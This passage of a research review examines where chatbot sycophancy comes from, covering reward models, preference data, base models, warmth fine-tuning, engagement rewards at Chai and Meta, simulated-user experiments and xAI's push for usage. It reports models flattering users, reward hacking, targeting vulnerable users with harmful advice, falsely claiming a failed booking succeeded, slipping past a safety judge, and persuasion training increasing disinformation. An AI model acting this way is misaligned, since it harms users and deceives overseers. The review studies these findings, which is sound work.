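where m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting replies. In the first example above, λ is 0.5, which cancels the agreeing replies' advantage and keeps their share at 30%. The paper proves that, of all the models that are no more sycophantic than the starting one, this method gives the one closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. But it leaves in place any sycophancy the model already had. It also requires a program that can detect agreement with a false belief, and training may exploit that program's mistakes. The researchers did not train a model with the penalty.

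They tested whether real reward models have the tilt that their theory describes. For each of a set of factual questions with a false suggestion from the user, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions, so on most questions the scores favoured correcting the user. Best-of-N sampling increased sycophancy on the questions where agreeing replies scored higher and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. This may explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results, since a single reward model can favour agreement on some questions and correction on others.

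### What three sets of ratings reward

Users are often right, so a rater who prefers agreement is not necessarily rewarding flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta tried to separate the two in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They count a reply as sycophantic only if it validates a claim it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. They use a language model to judge whether the user's claim is valid and to place the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The model matched the majority verdict of three human graders on 92% of 299 test cases.

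The researchers applied the grader to 41,783 instances from three sets of human preferences. Each gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Who chose | Overall gap (points) | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, as if they had written the request | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
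| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public comparing models | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the most common result was that both replies were equally agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for validation is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This undermines the idea that raters generally teach models to flatter.

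That is a fair reading of HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, but it fits Chatbot Arena less well. There, the gap for invalid moral claims is 23.4 points, much larger than the gap for valid factual claims. People who brought a bad argument about a quarrel or a moral question tended to vote for the reply that took their side. But when the researchers measured inappropriate agreement with a simple yes-or-no test, the preferred replies in Chatbot Arena did only slightly worse than the rejected ones, so many of those votes may have gone to replies that challenged the user more gently rather than ones that endorsed the argument outright.

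The three datasets differ in their raters, questions and instructions, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters most. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings favour agreement most when the person who wrote the message also judges the replies, because that person may believe the mistake in the message. Chatbot Arena works this way, as do the thumbs-up clicks that OpenAI used in April 2025. Nobody has yet tested the conjecture by having message writers and strangers rate the same replies.

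Ratings could also produce sycophancy even if every rater behaves sensibly. If most users in a dataset are right, most of the preferred replies will agree with them. A reward model trained on those choices may learn to score agreement highly in general, including when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest rebalancing the data to include enough cases where the user needs correcting. They did not train any models on the three datasets, so their results show what the ratings reward but not how much of it a model would learn.

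Meta trains models on human preferences, so it has an interest in finding that ratings are mostly harmless. But the paper's findings still leave developers responsible, because the table suggests that a company's choice of annotators, instructions and data can change the size of the preference for agreement and even reverse it.

### People who rate advice about themselves

The preference for agreement seems clearest when people ask about their own conduct. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from 11 models with advice from people, mostly Reddit users and professional columnists. The models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often than the people did. The models also sided with the poster 51% of the time on 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which the community had decided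 that the poster was in the wrong.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a critical chatbot over eight exchanges. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts.

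People also liked the sycophantic replies more. In both the live chats and one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, participants rated the quality of these replies 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use the sycophantic model again for similar questions (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 2025 preprint). They also trusted it 6–9% more. In their written comments, they described the sycophantic model as objective or fair about as often as the critical one, which suggests that many did not notice the flattery.

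Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to reduce sycophancy, because the trait that harms users' judgement also attracts them. Their experiments support the claim that it attracts users, but the live study compared the flattering chatbot only with a harsh critic, which the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". A chatbot that was both sympathetic and frank might have scored as well as the flattering one. The researchers also asked people whether they would return but did not observe whether they did.

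If models flatter because only the user's opinion counts, a developer could also train on other people's opinions. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues did this with simulated people in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026). For each question about a conflict, a model listed other people the advice might affect, such as the user's partner or colleagues, and judged whether each would find a given reply acceptable. The researchers trained the model to prefer replies that everyone, including the user, could accept over replies that at least one person would reject.

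This training cut how often the model cleared Reddit posters whom the community had blamed, from 75.0% to 34.1%. When given pairs of posts that told the same conflict from opposite sides, the trained model found both narrators blameless in 26.6% of pairs, down from 62.9%. The researchers trained the model separately for each kind of test, so the gains may be smaller on unfamiliar questions. Even so, the same starting model became much less flattering when the training preferences no longer came only from the user's side.

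### What models do before anyone rates them

A base model has been through pretraining but no later training, so it has never been rewarded for pleasing anyone. If it already defers to users, human ratings cannot be the origin of that behaviour. Earlier studies of base models contradicted one another, so *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models from five families. Each family included a base model and at least one version with further training.

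The researchers asked multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability the model gave each option. They then added a sentence naming a wrong option before the question, such as "I think the answer is B", and measured how far it shifted the probabilities, which they call the push. An answer changes only if the push is at least as large as the right answer's original lead.

Later training makes models more certain, so a model may change its answer less often even if users' claims influence it more. Suppose, with invented numbers on a log-odds scale, that a base model favours the right answer by 1 and a user's claim pushes it by 1.5 towards the wrong one. The model changes its answer. After further training, it favours the right answer by 4 and the same claim pushes it by 2, so it keeps its answer even though the claim influences it more. Sycophancy would appear to have fallen on a test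 that counts only changed answers.

Yao and colleagues found that every base model already shifted towards a claim in the prompt. The base models also gave some speakers more weight than others, for example a professor more than a stranger who is usually wrong. The researchers made ten such comparisons on four sets of questions, and the base models and their finished versions agreed on the direction of the difference in 196 of 200 cases. Merely mentioning an option, without suggesting it was right, had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement, so some of the shift is not deference.

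The results were different in conversation. When the user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept it. Every version with further training gave up correct answers more often than its base model, even when the two had been equally sure. On the questions they had been least sure about, the finished models gave up more than half of their correct answers. When the user's second message named a wrong alternative, models with further training switched to it 61–100% of the time, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question.

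This shows that developers' later training adds a kind of sycophancy, but not that ratings cause it. In the Tülu 3 family, the version that had only been fine-tuned on example replies gave way most often, and training on preferences then made it give way less. In the OLMo 2 family, the tendency grew at every stage. The finished Qwen 2.5 model was better than its base model at keeping to answers it was sure of, so a model can go through the whole process without becoming more likely to give way on such answers. The study covers short exchanges and mostly small models that answer with a single letter. Larger models that reason before they answer may behave differently.

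### Warmth, rubrics and user profiles

Fine-tuning on examples can make a model sycophantic even if nobody rates its replies. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real chatbot conversations and had the chatbots' replies rewritten in a warmer style, keeping the content the same as far as possible. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. The dataset was small by industry standards, with 3,667 pairs of messages according to the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025).

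Models trained to be warmer made more mistakes than the originals on questions about medicine, general knowledge and conspiracy theories, with error rates 7.4 percentage points higher on average. When the user also stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points. Most of that gap therefore reflects a general loss of accuracy, and about four points are specific to users who are wrong. When the user expressed sadness, the gap was 11.9 points.

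To check whether fine-tuning itself caused the damage, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models did about as well as the originals, or better. The warm models kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model on one test, so a developer that relied on such tests might not notice the damage. Telling a model in its system prompt to be warm had a similar effect, but a weaker and less consistent one.

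Developers also replace human raters with a language model that grades replies against a rubric, a written list of what to reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied whether a rubric for a good quality could accidentally reward agreement. They asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for values such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony, for example, favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

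They then trained copies of a small Llama model for 1,000 steps, using a grader that stressed either one of 20 values or its opposite. The copies trained to show the value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test replies, compared with 36.9% for the copies trained towards the opposite, a difference of 2.95 points. Copies trained with a neutral rubric did so in 37.9%, so stressing the values added only about two points. The gap appeared for all 20 values and was still growing when training stopped. But the researchers had picked these values because they were likely to have this effect. When they tried 20 random values, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can make a model more sycophantic, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens in commercial training.

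The largest effect in the Meta study came from giving models a profile of the user, without any training. Many assistants keep such a profile and place it before each new message. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages from invented users, with or without a one-paragraph profile of the person. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. Every model showed an increase, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to information that fitted the user. The increase was smaller when a long conversation came between the profile and the message.

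These tests used artificial profiles and messages written to invite agreement, so the figures do not estimate how often real users encounter the problem. Even so, product decisions about whether to remember users, and where to put those memories, can make a model more sycophantic.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers use "sycophancy" for several behaviours. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier research and found five main ways of measuring it, including giving the model a description of the user and asking "Are you sure?". They also noted that none of the studies measured whether people perceived the replies as sycophantic. A model that does badly on one test may do well on another. Yao and colleagues found this with base models, which defer to a claim in the prompt but mostly resist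 a bare objection.

Sharma and colleagues and the Meta team both analysed HH-RLHF and found a modest preference for agreement, but they measured it differently. Sharma and colleagues estimated the effect of matching the user's views when replies were equal in truthfulness and other qualities, which isolates the preference for agreement. The Meta team compared whole replies and sorted them by whether the user was right, which shows where that preference does harm. Raters can have a real preference for agreement that seldom does harm, because users are usually at least partly right. Cheng and colleagues found a stronger preference partly because they studied personal conflicts, in which people have a stake in being told they were right.

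No study measures how much of a commercial model's sycophancy comes from pretraining, ratings or product design. Base models learn deference from text that people wrote long before any company measured whether users liked its chatbot. Post-training can still increase that deference. In three of the five model families that Yao and colleagues tested, the finished model gave a professor's or a user's claim several times as much weight as its base model did. Developers' choices explain more of the tendency to back down when users object, since it mostly appears after pretraining and varies with the training method. They also explain the extra sycophancy that comes with a warm style or a user profile, because each experiment changed only that factor.

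Human ratings are therefore one of several causes of flattery. Their effect depends on who rates, what they rate and how heavily the developer trains on the ratings. The experiments do not show why any company made the choices it did.

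## Experiments that reward models for retention, approval, sales or votes

Labellers' ratings are a stand-in for what a company wants from its users. In some experiments, developers and researchers have instead rewarded models for something closer to the business goal, such as longer conversations, return visits, heart reactions, sales or votes. The companies experimented on real users, while academic researchers mostly used simulated ones, which let them train models to behave harmfully without exposing anyone to that behaviour.

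### Chai's reward for keeping people talking

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues set out to make the chatbot behind these characters more engaging. They saw no need to pay labellers, because users already show what engages them by continuing to chat or leaving.

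The main labelling rule turns every conversation into training data automatically. The last K replies before the user leaves get a label of 0, and all the earlier ones get a 1. With K = 2, a conversation of ten replies produces eight 1s and two 0s. The last replies get a 0 even if the user left for an unrelated reason, such as going to bed. Another rule gives a reply a 0 if the user pressed the button for a different answer, and a 1 if not.

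The team trained a small reward model to predict these labels. Each time a user wrote a message, Chai's chatbot drafted four replies and the app showed the one the reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-N sampling. This didn't change the chatbot's weights, so it kept its existing dispositions, and users saw a different selection of what it tended to write. The team regarded this as a first step towards reinforcement learning, which would have changed the model itself.

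Irvine and colleagues report that conversations became up to 70% longer, although the largest increase in the experiments they describe in detail is about 54%. They also report that retention, the share of users who come back after a given number of days, rose by more than 30% in A/B tests with at least 10,000 new users in each group. That increase is relative, so if 10% of users would come back on day 30 without the reward model, about 13% would with it.

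A month-long test compared three reward models with having none:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Rewarding the model when users continued the conversation lengthened conversations the most but improved retention the least. People were more likely to return when the app avoided replies they would have rejected, which seems more like ordinary quality than a trick to hold their attention. A company that rewards conversation length because it wants loyal users may therefore be rewarding the wrong thing.

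The experiment doesn't show whether the change was benign, because the team did not measure harm. They didn't check whether the winning replies were more flattering, more manipulative or less accurate than the ones the app discarded.

### Meta's reward for hearts

Meta went further and trained a model's weights on users' reactions. Users of its Meta AI assistant can give a message a heart by holding a finger on it, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues chose this signal partly because it was linked to retention. Users whose share of hearted messages on their first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in their second week. This is only a correlation, and people who already liked the assistant may have been more likely both to give hearts and to return.

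The team trained a reward model on a million messages to predict hearts, and added its score to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then compared models trained with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on the hearts score. Each model answered at least a million real prompts.

Users gave 9.7% more hearts to the model with the moderate weight and 28% more to the one with the high weight. Because hearts are rare, the larger gain is only about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of under 1% to almost 19%.

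The models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, without writing longer replies. They also did worse by Meta's other standards. The average helpfulness score fell by 4% at the moderate weight and 16% at the high one. The rate of safety violations on a set of test prompts rose from 11.4% to 12.8% at the moderate weight and 12.7% at the high one.

The strangest effect was that the models said goodbye more often. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and then 2.8%, and both models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. One model answered a greeting by telling the user it had been nice chatting. People often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model had learned to produce the farewell without the good conversation that usually comes before it. This is reward hacking,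 or earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend.

The company wants people to keep chatting, but it had trained the model to say goodbye to them. Anyone who watched only the number of hearts would have considered the experiment a success.

The reward model had other faults that could matter more in a less closely watched product. It sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because users rarely give hearts to refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the problem. The reward model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones. The experiment shows that rewarding hearts changed the model's tone and some of its habits. Han and colleagues did not report a test for sycophancy, so it is unclear whether the reward also made the model agree with users' mistakes.

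The team also suggests using the reward model, without any training, to help decide which models to release. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its average score predicted changes in the rate of hearts with a correlation of 0.95. They suggest combining it with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because on its own it would mostly reward a positive tone.

### Why Meta's character team stopped short of training on clicks

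Meta's AI character team also wanted engagement but drew a more cautious conclusion about users' reactions. It measured "breadth", the average share of days on which people used the product, and "depth", the average amount of use among those who used it at all. Nie and colleagues report that the largest gains for a new model were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

Version 12 is an example of Goodhart's law, since the reward model's score went up while the engagement it was supposed to predict went down. Training had pushed version 12 so far that the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from internal testers. When version 12 went live, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. It had also begun to overuse emojis. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a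 warning.

Nie and colleagues considered models of users' reactions unsuitable as direct rewards. People often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a useful clarifying question and click it when the final answer arrives, so the signal rewards long answers more than questions. Users also tend to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. The team links this to the sycophancy in ChatGPT, which OpenAI had partly attributed to a thumbs-up signal. Han and colleagues had found the same pattern with heart reactions. The rate of positive clicks also varies between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can score the type of conversation instead of the quality of the reply.

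The team instead used predicted reactions only to choose fine-tuning examples. This limits the predictions' influence but does not remove it, because the model still learns from the chosen examples.

By the team's own measures, the share of the characters' replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60% over 15 versions, and the share that lectured the user fell from about 25% to under 18%. Needless refusals in real users' conversations fell from over 20% to under 5%. Any of these changes could make people chat more, and so could the images Meta added during the same period. Letting characters make images on request raised breadth by 1.7%, and a version that included other improvements and also let characters offer images unasked raised it by another 2.1%.

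A model's habits can also grow without being rewarded. In one experiment, researchers hid all emojis from the reward model, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversations it trained on, though an outsider who saw only the extra emojis would probably have blamed the reward.

The version that Meta launched publicly in July 2024 scored lower on tests of general ability than the general-purpose Llama model of the same size: 50.5% compared with 68.0% on difficult maths, and 66.6% compared with 86.0% on coding. Meta had not yet trained on large-scale public traffic, so these losses probably came from specialising in character chat more generally. The paper's list of response measures covers tone, formatting, refusals and instruction-following, but not flattery, emotional dependence or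 how users fared afterwards.

### Training on users who reward bad advice

Researchers testing whether users' approval can teach a model to harm them have mostly had to simulate the users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment. The researchers started with a small Llama model that had already been through safety training and put it in four situations: acting as a therapist to people tempted by things such as drugs, gambling or theft, trying to book tickets with a tool that always failed, advising people who were considering a risky activity for the first time, and answering political questions.

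Another language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers collected 160 conversations of a given kind, treated the ten best-rated as thumbs-up and the ten worst-rated as thumbs-down, and discarded the rest. They then trained the model to write more replies like the first group and fewer like the second, and repeated the process with the new model.

At first, all the simulated users gave what the researchers call gameable feedback, meaning harmful behaviour could win their approval. The model became harmful within a few rounds. As a therapist, it told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that her plan to take medication from work and sell it was clever. When a booking failed, it claimed success or tried to talk the user out of the trip. Before training, it had almost never behaved like this except in the risky-activities scenario. Larger models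 from another family, Gemma 2, also became much more harmful.

Most real people probably wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging theft, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users. Most rated sound advice highly, and only some gave gameable feedback. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

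An example with invented ratings shows why a small minority is enough. Suppose a gameable user gives harmful advice a 9 and sound advice a 5, while everyone else gives harmful advice a 2 and sound advice a 7. With 2% of users gameable, the average rating for each strategy is:

- always sound advice: 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 7 = 6.96
- always harmful advice: 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.14
- harmful advice to gameable users only: 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 7 = 7.04

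Targeting gets more reward, but the difference is so small that it would hardly show in the average. If the model can only guess who is gameable, harmful advice has the higher expected reward when 9p + 2(1 − p) is greater than 5p + 7(1 − p), where p is the probability that this user is gameable. This happens when p is above about 56%. Being rare therefore does little to protect gameable users if something in the conversation identifies them.

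In the main experiment, the model could identify gameable users from a profile that came before the conversation, like the memories that many assistants keep. Gameable users' profiles included a trait suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and other users' profiles suggested independence. That seems like a strong hint, so Williams and colleagues ran follow-up tests without it, in which half the users were gameable.

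The model still learned to target gameable users when it had to identify them from clear hints in their messages. When the hints were subtle, it struggled after one message but managed after two. When the opening messages were identical and users could be told apart only later in the conversation, it behaved harmfully with 75% of gameable users and mistakenly with 20% of the others. In another test, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target users who liked red faster than it had learned to target those described as gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained model more careful at first.

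### Why the safeguards failed

The researchers tried two remedies that a company might use. They first mixed standard safety examples into every round of training, but harmful behaviour in therapy remained common even when these examples made up 75% of the data. The safety examples probably did not resemble the conversations in which harmful behaviour was rewarded, so the model could learn to behave well on the examples without changing how it acted in those conversations.

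They also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often reduced the harm but did not reliably stop it. In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model being trained still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, the judge stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather. This was harder for the judge to recognise as harm, and would be harder for a user to notice.

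Standard tests revealed little of the harmful behavior. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on tests of sycophancy and toxic language, and the model that targeted 2% of users showed no difference. Adding safety examples improved some scores, but the harm in therapy continued. When the researchers had the trained therapist model reason in writing before it answered, it almost always justified harmful advice as being good for the user. This reasoning could reassure a developer who read it, although Williams and colleagues caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

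The researchers acknowledge that some of their settings are unrealistic. In the booking setting, the tool always failed, and in the advice setting, risky choices such as taking up smoking led to good experiences that raised later ratings. They aimed to show that targeting can emerge, not to estimate how often it does.

### A 2026 follow-up with eleven models

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) later found that the result depends heavily on the model, the situation and the training method. The researchers adapted three of the four situations and trained 11 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights. Half the simulated users were gameable, and the researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated those users than the others.

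In the therapy setting, larger models were less likely to exploit gameable users, with a correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. In the other two settings, they were more likely to do so, with correlations of 0.81 for advice on risky activities and 0.72 for political questions. Further tests traced this difference to features of the settings. In therapy, the model played a counsellor and was given a profile that stated the user's weakness. In the other two, it was a general assistant and had to infer from the user's style whether they wanted validation. Greater ability seems to help a model resist an obvious opportunity to exploit a user when its role calls for care, but also to help it infer what a user wants to hear.

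In the therapy conversations, the larger models earned high ratings with replies that were much less harmful, because the simulated users also valued things like tone and a personal touch. The tactful reply in the first section's invented example worked the same way.

The training method also affects whether a model learns to write harmful replies. Eshuijs and colleagues had each model write five replies to the same message and learn from the differences in their ratings. With this method, a model that almost never writes a harmful reply will seldom have one to learn from. Williams and colleagues picked the highest-rated conversations out of 160, so a single harmful reply that happened to be rated highly could enter the training data. Eshuijs and colleagues found that rarely writing harmful replies no longer protected a model when training did not rely on the model's own replies. This could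 matter to a company that trains one model on replies written by other models.

Most existing safety tests did not predict which models would become harmful, which supports the earlier finding about benchmarks. A sycophancy test did, but only in settings where the model had to infer what the user wanted. The models were small and mostly from 2024 or earlier, and the study trained each on only 600 examples. It gives no evidence on whether the largest commercial models would follow the same pattern.

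### Competing for customers, voters and likes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used an audience's choice between competing messages as the training signal instead of the user's approval. They trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for real Amazon products, campaign speeches for real candidates, and social media posts about real news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

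For each item, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people each chose one. GPT-4o-mini played all of them using short character biographies, some of them for film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. In one training method, rejection fine-tuning, the researchers discarded the losing version and fine-tuned the model on the winner. In the other, text feedback, the model also learned to predict each audience member's comments on the two versions. This was meant to teach it which parts of a message had worked.

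El and Zou's headline results are 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, 4.9% more votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and 7.5% more engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The two figures in each pair are different kinds of percentage. The gains are percentage points above an even split, so "6.3% more sales" means that the trained model won about 56.3% of its contests with the untrained one. The harms are relative increases in behavior that was usually rare.

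The pairs for sales and votes also mix results from different models or training methods. The table keeps each model and method together.

| Task | Model and method | Contests won | Messages with the problem, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales (misrepresentation) | Llama, rejection | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| | Qwen, rejection | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% |
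| Election (disinformation) | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| | Qwen, rejection | 52.4% | 5.70% → 6.97% |
| Social media (disinformation) | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

The 188.6% increase comes from a single model, which went from about 17 disinformation posts to 49 in a test set of 1,024. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by 28.9%. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is weak evidence, because it amounts to three or four extra pitches. GPT-4o graded the messages three times, and in two of those runs it flagged the same share of pitches before and after training.

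The 188.6% rise in disinformation is also based on an unusually broad definition. The grader counted any number that was not in the source, whether or not it misled anyone. In the paper's example, a post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article had reported at least 78. Inventing a casualty figure is a fault, but it isn't what most people mean by disinformation.

It is also unclear how much of the harm came from competition. All the trained models learned from winning messages, so comparing them with untrained models cannot separate the effect of rewarding wins from the effect of fine-tuning a model on its own writing. Qwen's sales pitches add to the doubt, because rejection fine-tuning increased misrepresentation in them by more than half but barely increased sales.

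El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won at least as often on average as before, but the harms were less consistent. Misrepresentation rose by 18.0% on average and populist language in the speeches by 19.3%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Rewarding persuasion still made some kinds of message less honest, but the size and even the direction of the effect depended on the audience.

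The researchers also tested the sales pitches on real people. Thirty-eight participants compared pitches from Llama before and after training with text feedback, and preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), very close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This suggests that simulated customers can be a good guide to which pitch people like, although no participant spent any money. The comparison did not test whether people would have punished a false claim after receiving the product, or noticed one they could look up.

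### What real and simulated users can each show

Only the field tests can show that these rewards work as business tools, because in a simulation the researchers decide what the users will like. In the field tests, real people gave more hearts, chatted more and came back more often, and the gains were large enough to tempt a company. Han and colleagues also provide the clearest causal evidence about a commercial assistant.

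The field tests are poorly suited to finding the harm that Williams and colleagues describe. Suppose a chatbot learns to exploit 2% of its users, which makes them come back twice as often, and nothing changes for anyone else. Average use rises by 2%, slightly more than Meta gained by letting characters draw pictures on request, so an A/B test would record the exploitation as an improvement. The simulations can detect the exploitation because the researchers created the users, so they know which ones are vulnerable and can grade what the model tells them. But because the users are invented, the simulations cannot show how many real people would reward a chatbot for harming them.

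Williams and colleagues suspect that this has already happened. They note that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people towards serious harm occurred on platforms known to optimise for users' feedback, including Chai's. They write that the behaviour in the Chai case looks consistent with their results and could have come from the company's training for engagement. But chatbots can also give dangerous replies without any such reward, and nobody has compared Chai's chatbots trained with and without that reward in such conversations.

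A company could make that comparison without putting more users at risk. Meta, for example, already had conversations from three assistants that differed only in how strongly they were rewarded for hearts. It could grade those conversations for flattery and harmful encouragement, and look separately at users who seemed distressed or dependent. Neither Meta paper reports doing this.

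## Executives' usage targets at xAI and Meta

The teams at Chai and Meta that rewarded chatbots for users' reactions published their methods. Evidence of pressure from the head of a company is usually less tidy, and consists of interviews with staff, leaked documents and emails from lawsuits. Enough of this evidence is available to examine two companies, xAI and Meta. Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in 2023. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave directions about its companion chatbots.

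### Musk's push for time spent with Grok

In the spring of 2025, Musk left his post in the US government and became a constant presence at xAI's offices, sometimes sleeping there. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin describe what followed in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation published in February 2026. It draws on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and X, Musk's social network.

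Two of their sources said that Musk promoted a new metric in meeting after meeting, "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent talking to Grok. He wanted Grok to catch up with ChatGPT, which consistently topped the app store rankings while Grok was dozens of places lower.

Time spent is a poor measure of usefulness. A person who gets the right answer in a minute and leaves adds 60 seconds, while a person who has to ask five times might add 300. Chai's experiment suggested that longer chats may not do much to bring people back. No public document shows that xAI used active seconds as a reward signal or to choose which model to launch, so the metric's influence on Grok depends on what staff changed to raise it.

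Weeks before Musk officially left government, xAI sent its human data team a waiver asking members to pledge to work with sexual and other disturbing material. The team oversees hundreds of "AI tutors", who label Grok's outputs to improve them. Human resources later told the team to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable with explicit content. Some employees took the waiver as a sign that xAI would now produce whatever attracted and kept users. According to the Post, Musk's campaign for the metric came after he left government, so the metric probably didn't cause the waiver, though both may have come from the same wish to make Grok popular.

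### Companions with instructions to be jealous

In July 2025, xAI released two animated companions in the Grok app, a woman called Ani and a man called Valentine. Conger's *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions* reports that anyone could use them by entering a birth year that made them over 18. Users earned points for long conversations and for sharing their hopes and dreams, and they unlocked racier content as they moved up levels.

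The Post obtained the companions' instructions from the source code of Grok's website. Ani's instructions were to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION", to be extremely jealous and to shout expletives when jealous. Another companion's instructions called for a connection that leaves users "breathless and wanting more right now". A third set of instructions was to offer a fun question or a random story if the conversation stalled.

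These are system prompts, and they are the clearest link in either case between a wish to hold attention and a chatbot's behavior. One user, Carlos, told Conger that he had been talking to Ani four or five times a day. He said that when he told Ani he was married and wanted to stop the intimate conversations, it swore at him and expressed jealousy. This is one user's account, but the behavior he described closely matches the prompt's instructions.

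Ani's prompt does not show that Grok itself had become possessive. But a prompt like this only works if the model will play the part, which depends on its training.

### Training on sexual material

xAI originally told several teams to skip sexual and other sensitive material when they reviewed Grok's data, so as not to teach the chatbot to make it. By the summer of 2025 the rule had changed, according to two of the Post's sources. A person who worked on the image generator was told that it was fine to label AI-generated nudes. An employee who worked on audio recognition said the team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations, which sometimes included depictions of sexual violence.

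How much this changed Grok depends on what the new data was for. Learning to recognise explicit speech doesn't necessarily teach a model to produce it, and labels on nude images can be used to train a model either to make such images or to avoid them. But one manager told the reporters that sexual recordings came up as the team worked to train Grok to take part in such interactions. These accounts make it likely that xAI trained Grok to be more sexual, but nobody outside the company has compared the model before and after the rule changed.

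### The image scandal

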